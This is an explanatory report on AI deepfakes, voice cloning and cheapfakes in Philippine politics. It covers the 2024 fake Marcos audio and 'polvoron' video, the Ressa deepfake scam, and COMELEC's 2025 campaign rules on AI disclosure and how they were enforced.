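# Gelo Gonzales on AI deepfakes and disinformation in Philippine elections and politics

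## Who Gelo Gonzales is, and the politics he reports on

Gelo Gonzales is a technology journalist at Rappler, a Philippine news website known for its fact-checking and its legal battles under former president Rodrigo Duterte. He covers devices, online platforms and new technology. Since 2024, this beat has increasingly overlapped with national politics. In April of that year, a fake recording imitated President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. ordering the military to act against a foreign country. That September, the Commission on Elections (COMELEC), the constitutional body that runs and polices Philippine elections, issued Resolution 11064, its rules on social media and AI for the 2025 campaigns. In June 2025, a month after the midterm vote, allies of Vice President Sara Duterte, Rodrigo's daughter, shared an AI-made video opposing her impeachment.

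Gelo Gonzales read a lot of video game magazines when he was young and got his start in publishing by writing for one, according to *About Gelo Gonzales*, his author page at Rappler. He then spent seven years as a writer and editor at FHM.com.ph, the website of a men's magazine, and its publisher Summit Media, where he covered cars, basketball, gadgets and games. He joined Rappler in 2016, the year Rodrigo Duterte won the presidency with the help of a very active following on Facebook. According to the page, he has since covered gadgets and the platforms that have reshaped people's lives. The page listed him as tech editor as of November 2025, but it is unconfirmed whether he still holds that title a year later.

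What follows draws on no article under his byline, and so it attributes to him no opinion on deepfakes, election rules or platform labels.

That caution matters because several other people work on the same subjects. Gemma Mendoza leads Rappler's work on disinformation, which combines data research, fact-checking and community workshops, according to Rappler's *About Gemma B. Mendoza*. An International Press Institute (IPI) conference programme lists Don Kevin Hapal as Rappler's head of data and innovation. The person most easily confused with Gelo Gonzales is Pipo Gonzales, who lectures in journalism at the University of the Philippines Diliman and belongs to the secretariat of Tsek.ph, a fact-checking coalition. He and Yvonne T. Chua wrote one of the more useful analyses of the 2025 campaign, *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race* (2025).

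Two Rappler pieces from 2023, whose authors are unconfirmed, give a fair idea of how the newsroom thought about AI before the Marcos fakes appeared. One of them, *Generation AI* (2023), is a first-person opinion essay from the early months of ChatGPT. Its writer ranks AI with the smartphone and social media as a disruption, and half-jokingly worries about staying useful. The essay is mostly about business models. The writer recalls that everyone loved Facebook until they understood how the company made money and what they had given up for a free service, and argues that reporters should therefore ask the new AI companies early on how they will make money and what they will do with people's data. The essay mentions disinformation in only one line, as an unanswered question.

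In a long year-end review of disinformation, Rappler (2023) reported that the expected flood of AI fakes had not arrived. It relied on the human rights group Freedom House, which found that governments in 47 countries used pro-government commentators to steer discussion, mostly through private firms. Freedom House found 16 countries where someone had used AI tools to distort information on political or social issues. The low cost of the tools was the worrying part. Venezuelan state media had aired fake American newscasters made with a service that charged $30 a month.

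The review's best local example is a paid TikTok campaign that involved no AI. The Filipino celebrity Maggie Wilson exposed a group of creators who had each taken around 8,000 pesos to attack her and her company, using the same script and hashtags. Observers then noticed that some of them had been promoting President Marcos's programmes in much the same way. If a few thousand pesos can hire a person with an audience, an AI tool has to be very cheap or very convincing to be worth using.

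Rappler predicted that existing networks would gradually adopt AI, and that prediction has been reasonably accurate. Two days before the 2025 midterms, Pipo Gonzales and Chua described AI fakes as more frequent and more targeted than before, but simpler edits were still the more widespread problem.

### Rappler

Rappler grew out of Move.PH, a Facebook page its founders launched in 2011, and its website followed in January 2012. Its best-known founder is Maria Ressa, who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize with the Russian journalist Dmitry Muratov. Mendoza and Glenda Gloria were also founders. Gloria succeeded Ressa as editor-in-chief, as Lacroix notes in an account of a talk she and Ressa gave at City St George's, University of London. Rappler's reporting on Rodrigo Duterte's government led to a series of prosecutions. Ressa said in a conversation published in June 2024 by Poynter, an American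 journalism institute, that the number of criminal cases had fallen from a peak of 11 to two, and that one of the two could still shut Rappler down.

Fact-checking is a large part of Rappler's work. It is one of the outlets that check posts for Meta, Facebook's owner, under the company's third-party fact-checking programme. For the 2022 election, Rappler and its partners built what Ressa called a four-layer pyramid: newsrooms checked claims, civic groups spread the corrections, researchers studied the networks behind the claims, and lawyers looked for ways to hold people to account. Ressa judged the result modestly, saying the country had moved "from hell to purgatory".

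Rappler is also a keen user of AI and, to some extent, a seller of it. It published guidelines on AI in 2023 and was the first Philippine media organisation to do so, according to the podcast AI-FLUENT. In DW Akademie's *Advancing dialogue with the help of AI*, an interview with the German broadcaster's training arm, Rappler's representative said the essential thing is for a newsroom to be open about what data it uses and what for. The interview also mentions AI-run public consultations, and market research that Rappler sells. According to Daily Guardian's *Artificial intelligence takes PHL by storm*, OpenAI chose Rappler as one of ten organisations to run experiments on how the public might help decide the rules for AI systems. Chua (2025), in *Newsrooms reinforce fight vs disinfo with AI tools*, describes Rai, an in-house chatbot that points users to verified information and election explainers.

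Rappler reports on companies it also works with, which is relevant when reading its AI coverage. It also labels the AI-written summaries that appear above some of its articles, with a notice that AI wrote them and that they may contain errors.

### Deepfakes, voice cloning, synthetic media and cheapfakes

Disinformation is false or misleading content that somebody spreads with the intent to deceive, whether or not they use AI. The terms below describe techniques. People in Philippine politics use them loosely, so each comes with an example to make its meaning clear.

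A **deepfake** is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Ressa became the subject of one in January 2024. Rappler's *Russian scam network circulates Maria Ressa deepfake through Facebook, Microsoft's Bing* (2024) describes how the makers took a real interview from November 2022, in which the American talk show host Stephen Colbert asked about Ressa's book and court cases, and replaced the sound so that Ressa seemed to describe earning money from Bitcoin. A newly created Facebook page carried the video, which drew 22,000 views in 21 hours. An advertisement on Microsoft's search engine Bing led to copies of the Rappler and CNN Philippines websites that contained the same video. The strongest sign that the video was fake was that the lips sometimes did not match the words.

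Rappler investigated with Qurium, a Swedish digital forensics group. The copied sites opened only for people using Philippine internet providers, which is good evidence that the makers wanted a Filipino audience. Qurium traced the sites to a scam network in which one party runs the web pages and collects names and phone numbers, a broker passes these on for a fee, and a third party sells the worthless goods. Each party can disclaim responsibility for the others. The evidence for a Russian origin was Cyrillic script, Russian-language content and a Moscow time stamp, which Qurium called a solid indication but not conclusive proof.

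Money may not have been the only motive. The Bing advertisements promoted no product and hinted at a scandal that would end Ressa's career. Cheryll Soriano, a communications professor at De La Salle University who helped spot the video, told Rappler that the video did harm even if nobody fell for the scam, because it discredited Ressa and copied the look of two news organisations to do it.

The platforms' response was patchy. Meta removed the video but left up the page that had posted it. Microsoft took down the advertisement, but within days a new one led to the same material at a new address. A Microsoft spokesperson also conceded that watermarks, the hidden marks that let software recognise AI content, can be removed. Tools to strip them out already exist, and anyone who runs an open-source generator can delete the code that adds them, which scammers have reason to do.

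**Voice cloning** means using AI to produce new speech in a particular person's voice from recordings of that person. The Ressa video depended on it, but a cloned voice can also deceive people without video, since audio alone has no lip movements to reveal the fake. GMA News' *What are deepfakes?* begins its explanation with the fake Marcos order of April 2024, which used voice cloning.

**Synthetic media** is a wider category that includes any audio, video or image generated by AI, whether or not it imitates a real person. In June 2025, allies of Vice President Sara Duterte shared a video in which two AI-generated schoolboys called the case against her politically motivated. Fortune (2025) reported that the video was soon exposed as a "deepfake", and many people would call it that, but it doesn't meet the stricter definition because it didn't imitate a real person. The distinction matters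 because a rule requiring labels on all AI content would cover the video, but a rule against impersonation would not.

A **cheapfake**, or shallowfake, is a misleading edit made without AI, such as a cut, a false caption or a changed playback speed. After Rodrigo Duterte's arrest in March 2025, a Facebook user posted footage of a large protest as if it showed Duterte supporters in the Netherlands. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, explained when it took up the case that the protest had taken place in Serbia and had nothing to do with Duterte. According to a statement Rappler (2025) filed in the case, the post had an overlay reading "Netherland", a caption about supporters there, and audio that borrowed from the protests against the Marcos dictatorship. Anybody with a phone could have made these edits. Fact-checkers had already rated similar clips false.

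### The Marcos–Duterte split

Filipinos elect their president and vice president separately, but Marcos and Sara Duterte ran as a team in the May 2022 election, and both won by wide margins. The alliance joined two political families. Marcos's father, also called Ferdinand, ruled from 1965, much of that time as a dictator, until an uprising drove him out in 1986. Sara Duterte's father was the outgoing president.

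Organised online campaigning helped them. In January 2022 Twitter suspended more than 300 accounts that had been promoting Marcos, under its rules on manipulation and spam. False stories about the family had already circulated for years. The most persistent was about a hoard of Marcos gold, and Rappler counts it among the lies that helped the campaign. In the first year of the new presidency Rappler checked 130 claims about the Marcoses, and 48 of them were still about the gold or the bank accounts that supposedly held it. The count shows that the story lasted, but it doesn't measure how many votes the story changed, and it depends partly on which claims Rappler chose to check. Marcos launched a campaign against fake news in June 2023.

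The alliance did not last. In October 2023 the House of Representatives, led by the president's cousin Martin Romualdez, denied Sara Duterte's offices the confidential funds they had requested. The two families also disagreed about foreign policy, since Marcos had turned back towards the United States after Rodrigo Duterte's friendliness to China. At a rally in January 2024, Rodrigo Duterte called Marcos a drug addict, and Marcos blamed the remark on Duterte's use of the painkiller fentanyl. Vice President Sara Duterte resigned from the cabinet that June. In November she said publicly that an assassin had instructions to kill Marcos, his wife and Romualdez if she were murdered.

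On 5 February 2025 the House impeached Sara Duterte, with 215 members signing the complaint, more than twice the number the constitution requires. The charges included misuse of confidential funds and the threat against the president. As in the United States, the House accuses and the Senate holds the trial. Conviction requires the votes of two thirds of the 24 senators and can bar the accused from public office for good. Many expected Duterte to run for president in 2028, and such a ban would prevent her from doing so.

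Five weeks later, on 11 March, police arrested Rodrigo Duterte at Manila's airport on an International Criminal Court warrant for alleged crimes against humanity over the killings in his war on drugs. They put him on a plane to The Hague the same day. His supporters saw the arrest as a kidnapping that Marcos had arranged, and the Serbian footage was one of many posts meant to make their anger look worldwide.

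The midterm election followed on 12 May 2025, with every House seat, half the Senate and thousands of local posts at stake. The winning senators would also sit in judgment on the vice president, which gave people a second reason to try to sway the vote. Neither family swept the Senate race. Marcos's slate took six of the twelve seats, and Bong Go, Rodrigo Duterte's longtime aide, won the most votes. The president's sister, Imee Marcos, who had quit the slate over the arrest, won a seat with Sara Duterte's endorsement. Rodrigo Duterte was elected mayor of Davao City while detained in The Hague.

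## The fake Marcos audio and the "polvoron" video of 2024

Two fakes of President Marcos spread in 2024, while his alliance with the Dutertes was falling apart. In April an audio clip used a cloned voice to tell the military to retaliate against China, and in July a blurry video seemed to show the president snorting white powder. Rappler covered both, but Gelo Gonzales does not appear to have written about either. Its sharpest commentary on the audio came from a colleague, Marites Vitug.

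### The April audio

The April fake was a slideshow with a voice-over. The pictures showed Chinese vessels in the South China Sea, according to the South China Morning Post's *‘Audio deepfake’ of Marcos Jnr ordering military action against China*. The fullest transcript is in VERA Files' *Audio clip of Marcos calling Duterte’s ‘gentlemen’s agreement’ with China treason FAKE* (2024), a fact check of a TikTok copy that ran for two minutes and 14 seconds. The voice switches between English and Filipino and claims to have told the country's soldiers to "retaliate against China if necessary". It then turns to the "gentleman's agreement", an alleged secret understanding between Rodrigo Duterte and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The voice calls this treason, announces an investigation and suggests that the Senate could summon Duterte.

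Much of the script drew on real political events. On 10 April, Marcos had told reporters he was horrified by the idea of a secret deal that compromised Philippine sovereignty. Senator Risa Hontiveros had asked the Senate to investigate and said the deal would be treason if it existed. Whoever wrote the script had Marcos use Hontiveros's word, treason, and added an order to fight.

The slideshow came from Dapat Balita, a YouTube channel. The channel had nearly 127,000 subscribers and 13 clips, all about tension with China, according to Daily Tribune's *Fake BBM's voice* (2024). According to one headline, the Philippines was about to attack China and Marcos had given the go-signal.

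The Presidential Communications Office denied the recording on 23 April. Rappler's *Malacañang flags deepfake audio of Marcos ordering military attack* (2024) quoted its statement: "No such directive exists nor has been made." Police asked YouTube and Facebook to deactivate the accounts behind the video and preserve their data, and both companies did so, according to Atlas News' *Pro-Duterte group or individual likely behind deepfake audio of Philippine president* (2024). But a second YouTube account with the same name reposted the videos, and the TikTok copy, online since 20 April, kept spreading after the denial. It had collected 149,900 likes by the time it came down.

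People who knew how Marcos talks found the audio unconvincing. The Philippine Star editorial *The deepfake menace* (2024) called the voice "obviously fake" because Marcos doesn't raise his voice or sound agitated in public. Vitug wrote in a Rappler newsletter that the fake was obvious on first listen, though someone on Telegram had sent it to her to ask whether it was real. Atlas News found the opposite fault, a flat delivery that lacked the emotion the words called for. Deep Media (2024), a detection company with a product to sell, scored the audio as at least 64% likely to be fake, which was less decisive than the human listeners' judgments.

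### Who made it

TIME's *Philippines Says ‘Foreign Actor’ Behind Deepfake of Marcos Urging Combat With China* (2024) reported that on 26 April the communications office said a "foreign actor" was probably responsible. The suspicion came from the Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT). Patricia Kayle Martin, the official who passed it on, did not elaborate, according to *'Foreign actor' seen behind BBM audio deepfake* (Flores, 2024). The Presidential Communications Office's *PNP identifies possible source of deepfake PBBM audio* reported that a police spokesperson said the next day that investigators had identified a possible source but were still determining the extent of that person's involvement. The police statement left open whether the source was in the Philippines or abroad.

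The most concrete clue was a Facebook page, also called Dapat Balita, whose managers were in the Philippines and Pakistan. The police statement in *ACG boosts cyber patrols, tracks culprits behind PBBM 'deepfake'* (Caliwan, 2024) dates the page to 19 April 2021. *Voice-Cloning as Crisis Threat* (Zagrusvon, 2025), a master's dissertation at Auckland University of Technology, gives 19 April 2024. A page created just before the fake would suggest preparation for it, while a three-year-old page looks more like an existing business in sensational news. The police date is probably right, and Atlas News also dates the page to April 2021.

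Atlas News argued for a third possibility, that a pro-Duterte group or individual made the video, perhaps with Chinese help. Its main evidence was that the video used phrases common among pro-Duterte and pro-China groups and blamed Marcos for the tension at sea. It also cited members of Congress who called the video opposition sabotage, but they were the president's political allies and offered no evidence. The case for Chinese help rested on the clip's quality, though the article also explains how a careful listener could tell it was fake. The script makes Marcos look reckless, which would suit Duterte's supporters, but it also accuses Duterte of treason.

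None of these attributions is well established. DICT was in a position to know more than outsiders but published no evidence. Atlas News published its reasoning, which is weak.

### Article 154 and the Cybercrime Prevention Act

The Philippine Star's *Social media users charged over Marcos deepfake* (2024) has a misleading headline. On 14 May a private group of social media broadcasters filed a complaint with the police, and its lawyer said the group had identified about ten people who uploaded the audio. The police asked the group to show that it had authority to complain on the president's behalf. They also warned that the case could take months, because an internet address does not directly identify a person.

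The complaint also covered a Reddit account whose posts allegedly ridiculed Marcos, the pastor Apollo Quiboloy and several officials, according to GMA News' *Social Media group files complaint over Marcos deepfakes*. More than a month after the upload, Vitug wrote that five government bodies were working on the case and none had produced anything conclusive. She blamed a lack of resolve, capacity and skill in digital forensics. No prosecution over the audio appears to have followed.

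The police and the complainants both relied on Article 154 of the Revised Penal Code, a law from 1930. It punishes anyone who publishes as news something false that may endanger public order or damage the interest or credit of the state. The maximum jail term is six months. The Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 adds two provisions:

- Section 6 raises the penalty by one degree when somebody commits an existing crime through information technology. For Article 154 that means up to six years in prison.
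- Section 4(b)(3) covers computer-related identity theft, which includes intentionally using another person's identifying information without the right to do so.

Neither law mentions AI, but a prosecution was still possible. A false presidential order to fight China fits the wording of Article 154 well. The identity theft charge is less certain, because a court would have to accept that a cloned voice is identifying information. The practical obstacle was finding the uploader.

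Officials have nevertheless kept asking for new laws. Within days of the denial, one congressman suggested treating such deepfakes as terrorism, and COMELEC later proposed banning them in campaigns. Escosio (2026) reported in *NBI seeks law vs troll farms, AI deepfakes* that the National Bureau of Investigation asked Congress in May 2026 for a clear legal basis to pursue troll farms, fake accounts and deceptive AI content. By June, lawmakers were proposing new penalties for online disinformation, Chua (2026) reported in *More moves to regulate online disinformation*. Heavier penalties would not have helped the police identify who ran Dapat Balita.

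### The delay before the denial

Zagrusvon tried to measure how long the fake circulated before anyone in authority contradicted it. The original video and its channel were no longer available, and five web archives had no copy of the page, so Zagrusvon used official statements, the time stamps on news reports, and vidIQ, a service that tracks daily statistics for YouTube channels.

vidIQ recorded about 1.24 million views for the channel in one day and then, the day after, a fall of 957,551 in its total. A fall like that can happen when the owner or YouTube removes videos, or when YouTube discounts fake views. Zagrusvon combined these figures with the titles of recent uploads and the TikTok copy of 20 April, and placed the first upload between 8 pm on 19 April and 8 pm on 20 April, Philippine time. The communications office posted its denial on Facebook at 8:31 pm on 23 April. The delay was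 therefore between 72 hours 32 minutes and 96 hours 31 minutes. The first newspaper report followed about two hours later, and the early coverage relayed the denial; Zagrusvon found no outlet that had exposed the fake first.

No equivalent figure exists for the platforms because YouTube did not publish when it acted. News that the channel was down came on 25 April, about five days after the upload. The fall in views leaves open the possibility that YouTube removed the video before the government spoke, though Zagrusvon does not claim this. If it did, the original was available for less than the three to four days the government took to respond.

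Zagrusvon's leading candidate for the clip is a video whose title says that Marcos ordered retaliation, but vidIQ dates it to 21 April in New Zealand time, after the reconstruction's upload window closes. The second candidate, which announces that the Philippines will attack China, has the right date and matches both a headline that Vitug quoted and the title in the complaint to police. The estimate of the delay is more plausible if the clip was this second video.

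Zagrusvon did not run any detection tool, although the dissertation's subtitle mentions "AI Detection Limits". Zagrusvon found only that users saw no label, warning or other sign that a platform had detected the fake. YouTube's systems may have missed it or flagged it internally without any public notice. On Facebook, a missing label is even weaker evidence that detection failed, because Meta's policy on manipulated media did not yet cover audio.

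Without the recording or any data on how it spread, Zagrusvon could not determine how many people heard it before the denial or how many believed it. A single incident also cannot show whether three to four days is a typical delay. Zagrusvon also strains the evidence by treating the quotation marks around "audio deepfake" in the South China Morning Post's headline as a Chinese attempt to create doubt, since Rappler put the same words in quotation marks.

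### The "polvoron" video

The second fake appeared on 22 July 2024, the morning of Marcos's annual State of the Nation Address. Its promoters named it after polvoron, a crumbly Filipino sweet, as a euphemism for cocaine. The rumour that Marcos used cocaine was already old. He had tested negative on a drug test in 2021, after Rodrigo Duterte said that one of the presidential candidates used cocaine.

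Unlike the audio, the fake video had public backers. A day before its premiere at a pro-Duterte rally in Los Angeles, Duterte's former spokesman Harry Roque told supporters in Canada that the video was "not AI" and had been authenticated. VERA Files followed up on that claim in *Polvoron video crumbles, AI experts find traces of facial manipulation*. Roque said that Claire Contreras, a vlogger known as Maharlika who had once supported Marcos, had authenticated the video in the United States. He did not respond when VERA Files asked for a certificate or report.

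The government responded on 23 July. The National Bureau of Investigation and the police compared the man's ear with the president's and said that two parts of the outer ear differed. Officials disagreed about how the video was made. The presidential adviser Larry Gadon said that the makers hadn't even bothered with deepfake AI, according to Manila Bulletin's *‘Mga bitter, amateur’*. On 25 July, Rappler published a fact check that flagged a face swap, according to an entry in CIMPLE, an online index of fact checks.

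VERA Files sent the video to the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, an Indian group that checks suspected AI fakes. The unit's first results, on a copy from 22 July, were mostly inconclusive. Detection tools look for small irregularities in the image, and poor quality can hide them. On 25 August Contreras herself uploaded a better copy, and the unit tested that as well:

| Tool | The unit's reading of the better copy |
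|---|---|
| SensityAI | Signs of a face swap, with the lower jaw apparently belonging to the original face |
| Hive | Traces of manipulation at several points, some too weak for a confident result |
| TrueMedia | 67% confidence of possible AI manipulation of the face; 45% for unusual patterns in facial features |

These results support a face swap but don't prove it. VERA Files corrected its article to clarify that the conclusions were the unit's interpretations, not direct outputs of the tools. The best supporting evidence came from GetReal Labs, a forensics company co-founded by the Berkeley professor Hany Farid. A face swap usually replaces the area between the ears, from eyebrow to chin, but not the ears themselves. Even with the poor copy, GetReal could compare the man's ears with those of Marcos at his July address, and it found differences in shape. The hairline and facial structure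 also looked different.

On 12 August, three weeks after the premiere, Contreras explained her own checks. She read aloud from a printed report of unknown origin, which listed five tests and found no tampering. She did not name the software or the experts. She said she had sought only to show that nobody had tampered with the video, and she could not explain how she knew the man was Marcos. This is a serious gap because an unedited video of a lookalike would pass every test for tampering.

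The Presidential Communications Office welcomed the unit's findings in September, presenting them in *Findings of experts on ‘polvoron’ video further vindicate PBBM* as further proof that the video was fake. Another vlogger told a House inquiry that she was convinced Roque had spread the video, and the encyclopaedia article *Polvoron video* lists an accusation of inciting to sedition against him.

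### Why the audio was easier to deny

The government was well placed to refute the audio. If Marcos had ordered the armed forces to retaliate against China, the military would have known, and some action would probably have followed. Nobody could check the video that way, because it supposedly showed private conduct at an unknown time and place. Marcos would also have had the same reason to deny it whether or not it was real.

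The audio also had no public figure defending it. Dapat Balita was anonymous and soon disappeared, whereas Roque and Contreras, who defended the video, had followers, a series of rallies and reputations to protect. They could dismiss the ear comparison because it came from agencies under the president, and independent experts needed a better copy of the video before they could say much about the face. The government therefore went two months without strong outside confirmation of its argument, though the argument was good.

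A denial also works less well against a rumour that people already believe. Duterte had called Marcos a drug addict six months earlier, so the video gave his supporters images to match an accusation they already knew. Soon Facebook personality Tio Moreno claimed that Marcos had finally told the truth about it, with a photograph of him beside Sara Duterte. PressOne.PH's *Facebook personality sinabing inamin na ni Marcos Jr. ang katotohanan* traced the photograph to a TikTok video of the Olympic gymnast Carlos Yulo and his girlfriend, who were answering accusations from Yulo's mother.

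## COMELEC's AI rules for the 2025 campaign and how they were enforced

In May 2024, a month after the fake Marcos audio, COMELEC chairman George Garcia proposed banning AI from campaign materials. By September the commission had settled on milder rules, Resolution 11064, which applied only to the 2025 elections. Candidates could use AI if they disclosed it, but using it to spread falsehoods for or against a candidate could be an election offence. Gelo Gonzales does not appear to have written about these rules.

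### From a ban to disclosure

Garcia sent the other commissioners a memorandum asking them to prohibit both AI and deepfakes in campaign materials because he thought they compromised the integrity of the election, according to VERA Files' *Deepfakes, AI-generated disinfo threaten 2025 polls, veteran journos warn*. He also argued that voters should see candidates as they really are, without technological help, ABS-CBN's *Comelec taps committee to study proposed AI, 'deepfake' use* reported in June. That argument applies to flattering AI portraits as well as to lies.

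Garcia soon retreated, telling BusinessWorld that people had exaggerated his request and that he and his colleagues believed a ban on AI "cannot be done". He may have meant only campaign materials, but he had asked for a ban on both AI and deepfakes in them. COMELEC was already editing its first rules on AI when it held a forum on them in July. By September Garcia was explaining to senators why there would be no outright ban, as the Inquirer reported in *No absolute ban of AI from poll campaign*.

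Danilo Arao, a journalism professor and a convenor of the election watchdog Kontra Daya, had objected sharply to the ban. He asked what wisdom there was in "banning a tool that can be either useful or weaponized". A ban on the tool would also not target the people who organise and pay for political disinformation. They have used several methods that don't need AI, and the Influence Industry Project's *Influence Campaigns in the Philippines*, a study of the 2025 midterms, describes how those methods have changed. Around 2019, troll farms were making fake accounts more lifelike because platforms were removing the crude ones. In 2022, small-time influencers became popular. More recent campaigns have returned to generic, basic methods, and the study tentatively links this to the platforms' loss of interest in policing them.

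A reasonable reply to Arao is that a regulator can enforce a ban on AI by showing only that a campaign used it, but must find out who runs the accounts and who pays to break up a network. Showing that a campaign used AI can itself be difficult, though, as the inconclusive first tests of the "polvoron" video showed. The September rules moved partly towards Arao's position by dropping the ban and covering bots, fake accounts and coordinated campaigns. Kontra Daya still asked COMELEC in November to repeal the rules, calling them censorship, the Inquirer reported in *Comelec asked*.

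Oliver Reyes, who teaches law at the University of the Philippines, wanted COMELEC to regulate the platforms instead of the campaigns. In VERA Files' *Comelec urged to regulate AI and deepfakes, not content*, he called this "more constitutionally sound because it is not their speech that is being regulated". He relied on the Supreme Court's distinction in *Chavez v. Gonzales* (2008) between rules about what people may say and content-neutral rules, which control only the time, place or manner of speech. Courts accept content-neutral rules more readily.

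Reyes's argument works for a rule that platforms must label all AI video, because the label would apply regardless of the message. It works less well for takedowns. If COMELEC asks Facebook to remove a video because it contains lies about a candidate, the request depends on the content, and the uploader loses the chance to speak. COMELEC's power over platforms is also uncertain. The constitution lets it supervise the use of franchises and permits for media during an election period, and the resolution classifies social media as mass media, but a foreign platform with no broadcasting franchise could argue that this power doesn't cover it.

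COMELEC's defenders can answer that false information also damages free debate. *Imperceptible Sleights* (Lokin, 2025), a law journal article on political deepfakes, starts from the premise that disinformation pollutes the discussion an election depends on. Garcia said in an October 2024 broadcast interview that the rules would not infringe candidates' freedom of expression, as the Inquirer reported in *Comelec justifies regulation of poll materials online*. By then, the louder complaints were about the freedom of expression of people who were not candidates.

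### Who had to register

COMELEC's resolution, *Guidelines on the Use of Social Media, Artificial Intelligence, and Internet Technology* (2024), covers digital campaigning for the national and local elections of 12 May 2025 and for the parliament of the southern Bangsamoro region. Candidates and parties had until 13 December 2024 to register their official accounts, websites, podcasts, blogs and vlogs. They also had to submit a notarised promise not to use these for disinformation or accept foreign funding for them. COMELEC would then publish the approved list.

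The original version also required registration from private individuals who ran pages mainly to promote or defeat a candidate. On 30 October the Makabayan bloc, a group of left-wing lawmakers, wrote to COMELEC, calling the rules "overbroad" and a threat to free speech and privacy. COMELEC gave way on registration, limiting the requirement to candidates and parties in an amendment publicised on 18 November (Chi, 2024, *Comelec drops social media registration rule for candidates' supporters*).

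### What an AI disclosure had to contain

Any campaign material from a candidate or party that used AI needed a disclosure within the material itself. It had to state that the content had been manipulated with AI, explain in detail how and how far, and confirm that everyone depicted had consented. The format depended on the medium:

- On an image, the notice had to be in a box or otherwise visibly set apart, in lettering at least as large as the largest text in the material.
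- A video needed both a written and a spoken notice, at the beginning and the end.
- An audio clip needed a spoken notice at the beginning and the end.

Campaigns also had to use watermarks, encrypted metadata or similar technology to record when they made the content and how they edited it.

Taken literally, these requirements are demanding. The resolution defines AI broadly enough to include software that helps write a slogan, and a poster with that slogan would need a notice as prominent as the slogan. The consent statement is the most restrictive part. A candidate who wanted to publish an AI video of a rival, even an obviously comic one with a large label, would have to declare that the rival had agreed to it, and few rivals would agree. For AI imitations of opponents, the disclosure rule therefore comes close to the ban that Garcia first proposed.

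### Offences and penalties

The resolution lists six kinds of misuse:

- false amplifiers, such as bots and groups full of fake users;
- coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which people work together to mislead the public online;
- deepfakes, cheapfakes and "softfakes", which are subtle edits that a viewer may not notice;
- fake and unregistered accounts;
- fake news;
- AI content without the required disclosure.

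Each of these counts only when somebody uses it to spread false information for or against a candidate or party, or about COMELEC and the election system. The list applies to "any individual", not just campaigns. It also covers misinformation, which the resolution defines as false information that people spread with or without intent to mislead, so a voter who shared a convincing fake in good faith would have reason to worry. The word "purposes" in the same article offers some defence.

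The legal basis for these offences is weaker than it appears from the list. The resolution relies mainly on Section 261(z)(11) of the Omnibus Election Code, which punishes spreading false and alarming reports to disrupt an election or confuse voters. The section covers matters such as the printing of ballots, a postponement, a change of polling place or the general conduct of the election. A cloned voice announcing that voting had moved to another day would fit well, but a fake video of a senator confessing to bribery would not obviously fit, because it is about a candidate's character.

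COMELEC also relied on the Fair Elections Act, which lets it make rules on election propaganda. The resolution cites the act as authority for treating breaches of those rules as election offences. Garcia used this argument when he told GMA Network that the sanction should be disqualification. He acknowledged "legal roadblocks", since no law then prohibited deepfakes, but said COMELEC would go ahead and that the Supreme Court could settle any claim that the commission was overstepping.

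The resolution sets no penalties of its own. Under Section 264 of the Omnibus Election Code, a person convicted of an election offence faces one to six years in prison without probation and loses the right to vote and to hold public office. A convicted political party pays a fine of at least 10,000 pesos. A conviction is unlikely before polling day because the campaign lasts only three months.

### A worked example

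Suppose that on 1 March 2025 a senatorial candidate's registered Facebook page posts an AI video, without a disclosure, in which a rival seems to admit taking bribes. The rules apply because the national campaign began on 11 February. Had the page posted the video in January, the candidate would have had a good defence, because under Philippine election law prohibitions on candidates take effect only when the campaign period starts.

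COMELEC's task force would then take these steps:

1. It preserves the evidence and makes an initial check of the report.
2. It issues a show-cause order, which requires the candidate and the campaign's social media manager to explain why they should not face a complaint.
3. It files an election offence complaint with COMELEC's Law Department. It can do this on its own initiative, without waiting for the rival to complain.
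4. It asks Facebook to take the video down. The request must give the exact web address and the provision violated, and an authorised official must sign it.
5. If Facebook refuses, or if the video may also break another law such as the Cybercrime Prevention Act, it refers the matter to other agencies.

Facebook would also have to tell viewers that the video was AI-made once the task force notified it. The resolution calls for the task force to act immediately but sets no deadline for platforms. It also describes no way for an uploader to appeal a takedown request.

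This candidate would be in serious trouble, and adding a label afterwards would not help, because the rival never consented. A candidate who failed to label a harmless AI clip of their own face would be in a better position. The missing label alone could bring a show-cause order and a takedown request, but it would probably not be an offence unless the candidate was also spreading a falsehood.

If an anonymous supporter posted the same bribery video, they would have no duty to register after the November amendment. Making or sharing the deepfake would still be an offence, but the task force couldn't send a show-cause order until the platform or the police identified the uploader. The investigation of Dapat Balita stalled at that step. The candidate who benefits could also deny knowing about the video.

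Reports differ even on whether COMELEC could request the removal of the supporter's video. Chi reported that the amendment ended takedown requests against private individuals who break campaign rules. GMA Network described a narrower change, which removed the affidavit that private individuals had to submit and the sanctions for not complying. The narrower reading seems more likely because the amendment rewrote the article on registration, which was only one of several places where the original rules provided for takedown requests. *COMELEC Social Media Rules*, a guide to the amended text by the law firm NDV Law, still covers AI disclosures and prohibited acts. If Chi is right, though, a campaign could avoid a takedown request, the quickest remedy, by having a friend post the video.

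A deepfake video soon targeted Makabayan's own candidates. Tsek.ph's *AI-aided red-tagging on the rise* describes the video, which a page called Gabay posted on 11 March 2025. It showed senatorial candidate France Castro and several others from the bloc dancing, leaping and boxing, and labelled them recruiters for the New People's Army, the armed wing of the Communist Party. Such accusations, known in the Philippines as red-tagging, can put people in physical danger. Makabayan's objection to registering ordinary supporters was still a good one, and a page set up to smear candidates would probably have ignored the requirement anyway.

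### The task force and its record

The Task Force sa Katotohanan, Katapatan, at Katarungan sa Halalan, whose name means truth, honesty and justice in elections, was responsible for enforcing these rules. COMELEC had set it up in July 2023 as the Task Force Kontra Fake News. The heads of COMELEC's information and law departments led a team of lawyers, investigators, cybersecurity staff and outside technical experts. The task force was supposed to review registrations, monitor registered and unregistered accounts, investigate reports and publicly correct falsehoods about the election itself.

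The resolution mentions digital forensics but names no detection tool. COMELEC sought help from DICT, the department that had blamed a "foreign actor" for the Marcos audio. Manila Bulletin's *DICT to aid Comelec in combating deepfakes, disinformation in 2025 polls* (2025) reported the request for help with detection mechanisms on 31 January, 11 days before the national campaign began. According to the UP Law Center's *Pledge to Combat Misinformation and Disinformation in the 2025 Elections*, the task force's partners in the police, civil society and election monitoring signed their pledge on 28 February, in the third week of the campaign. Some of this cooperation may have started earlier, but COMELEC was still making basic arrangements very late.

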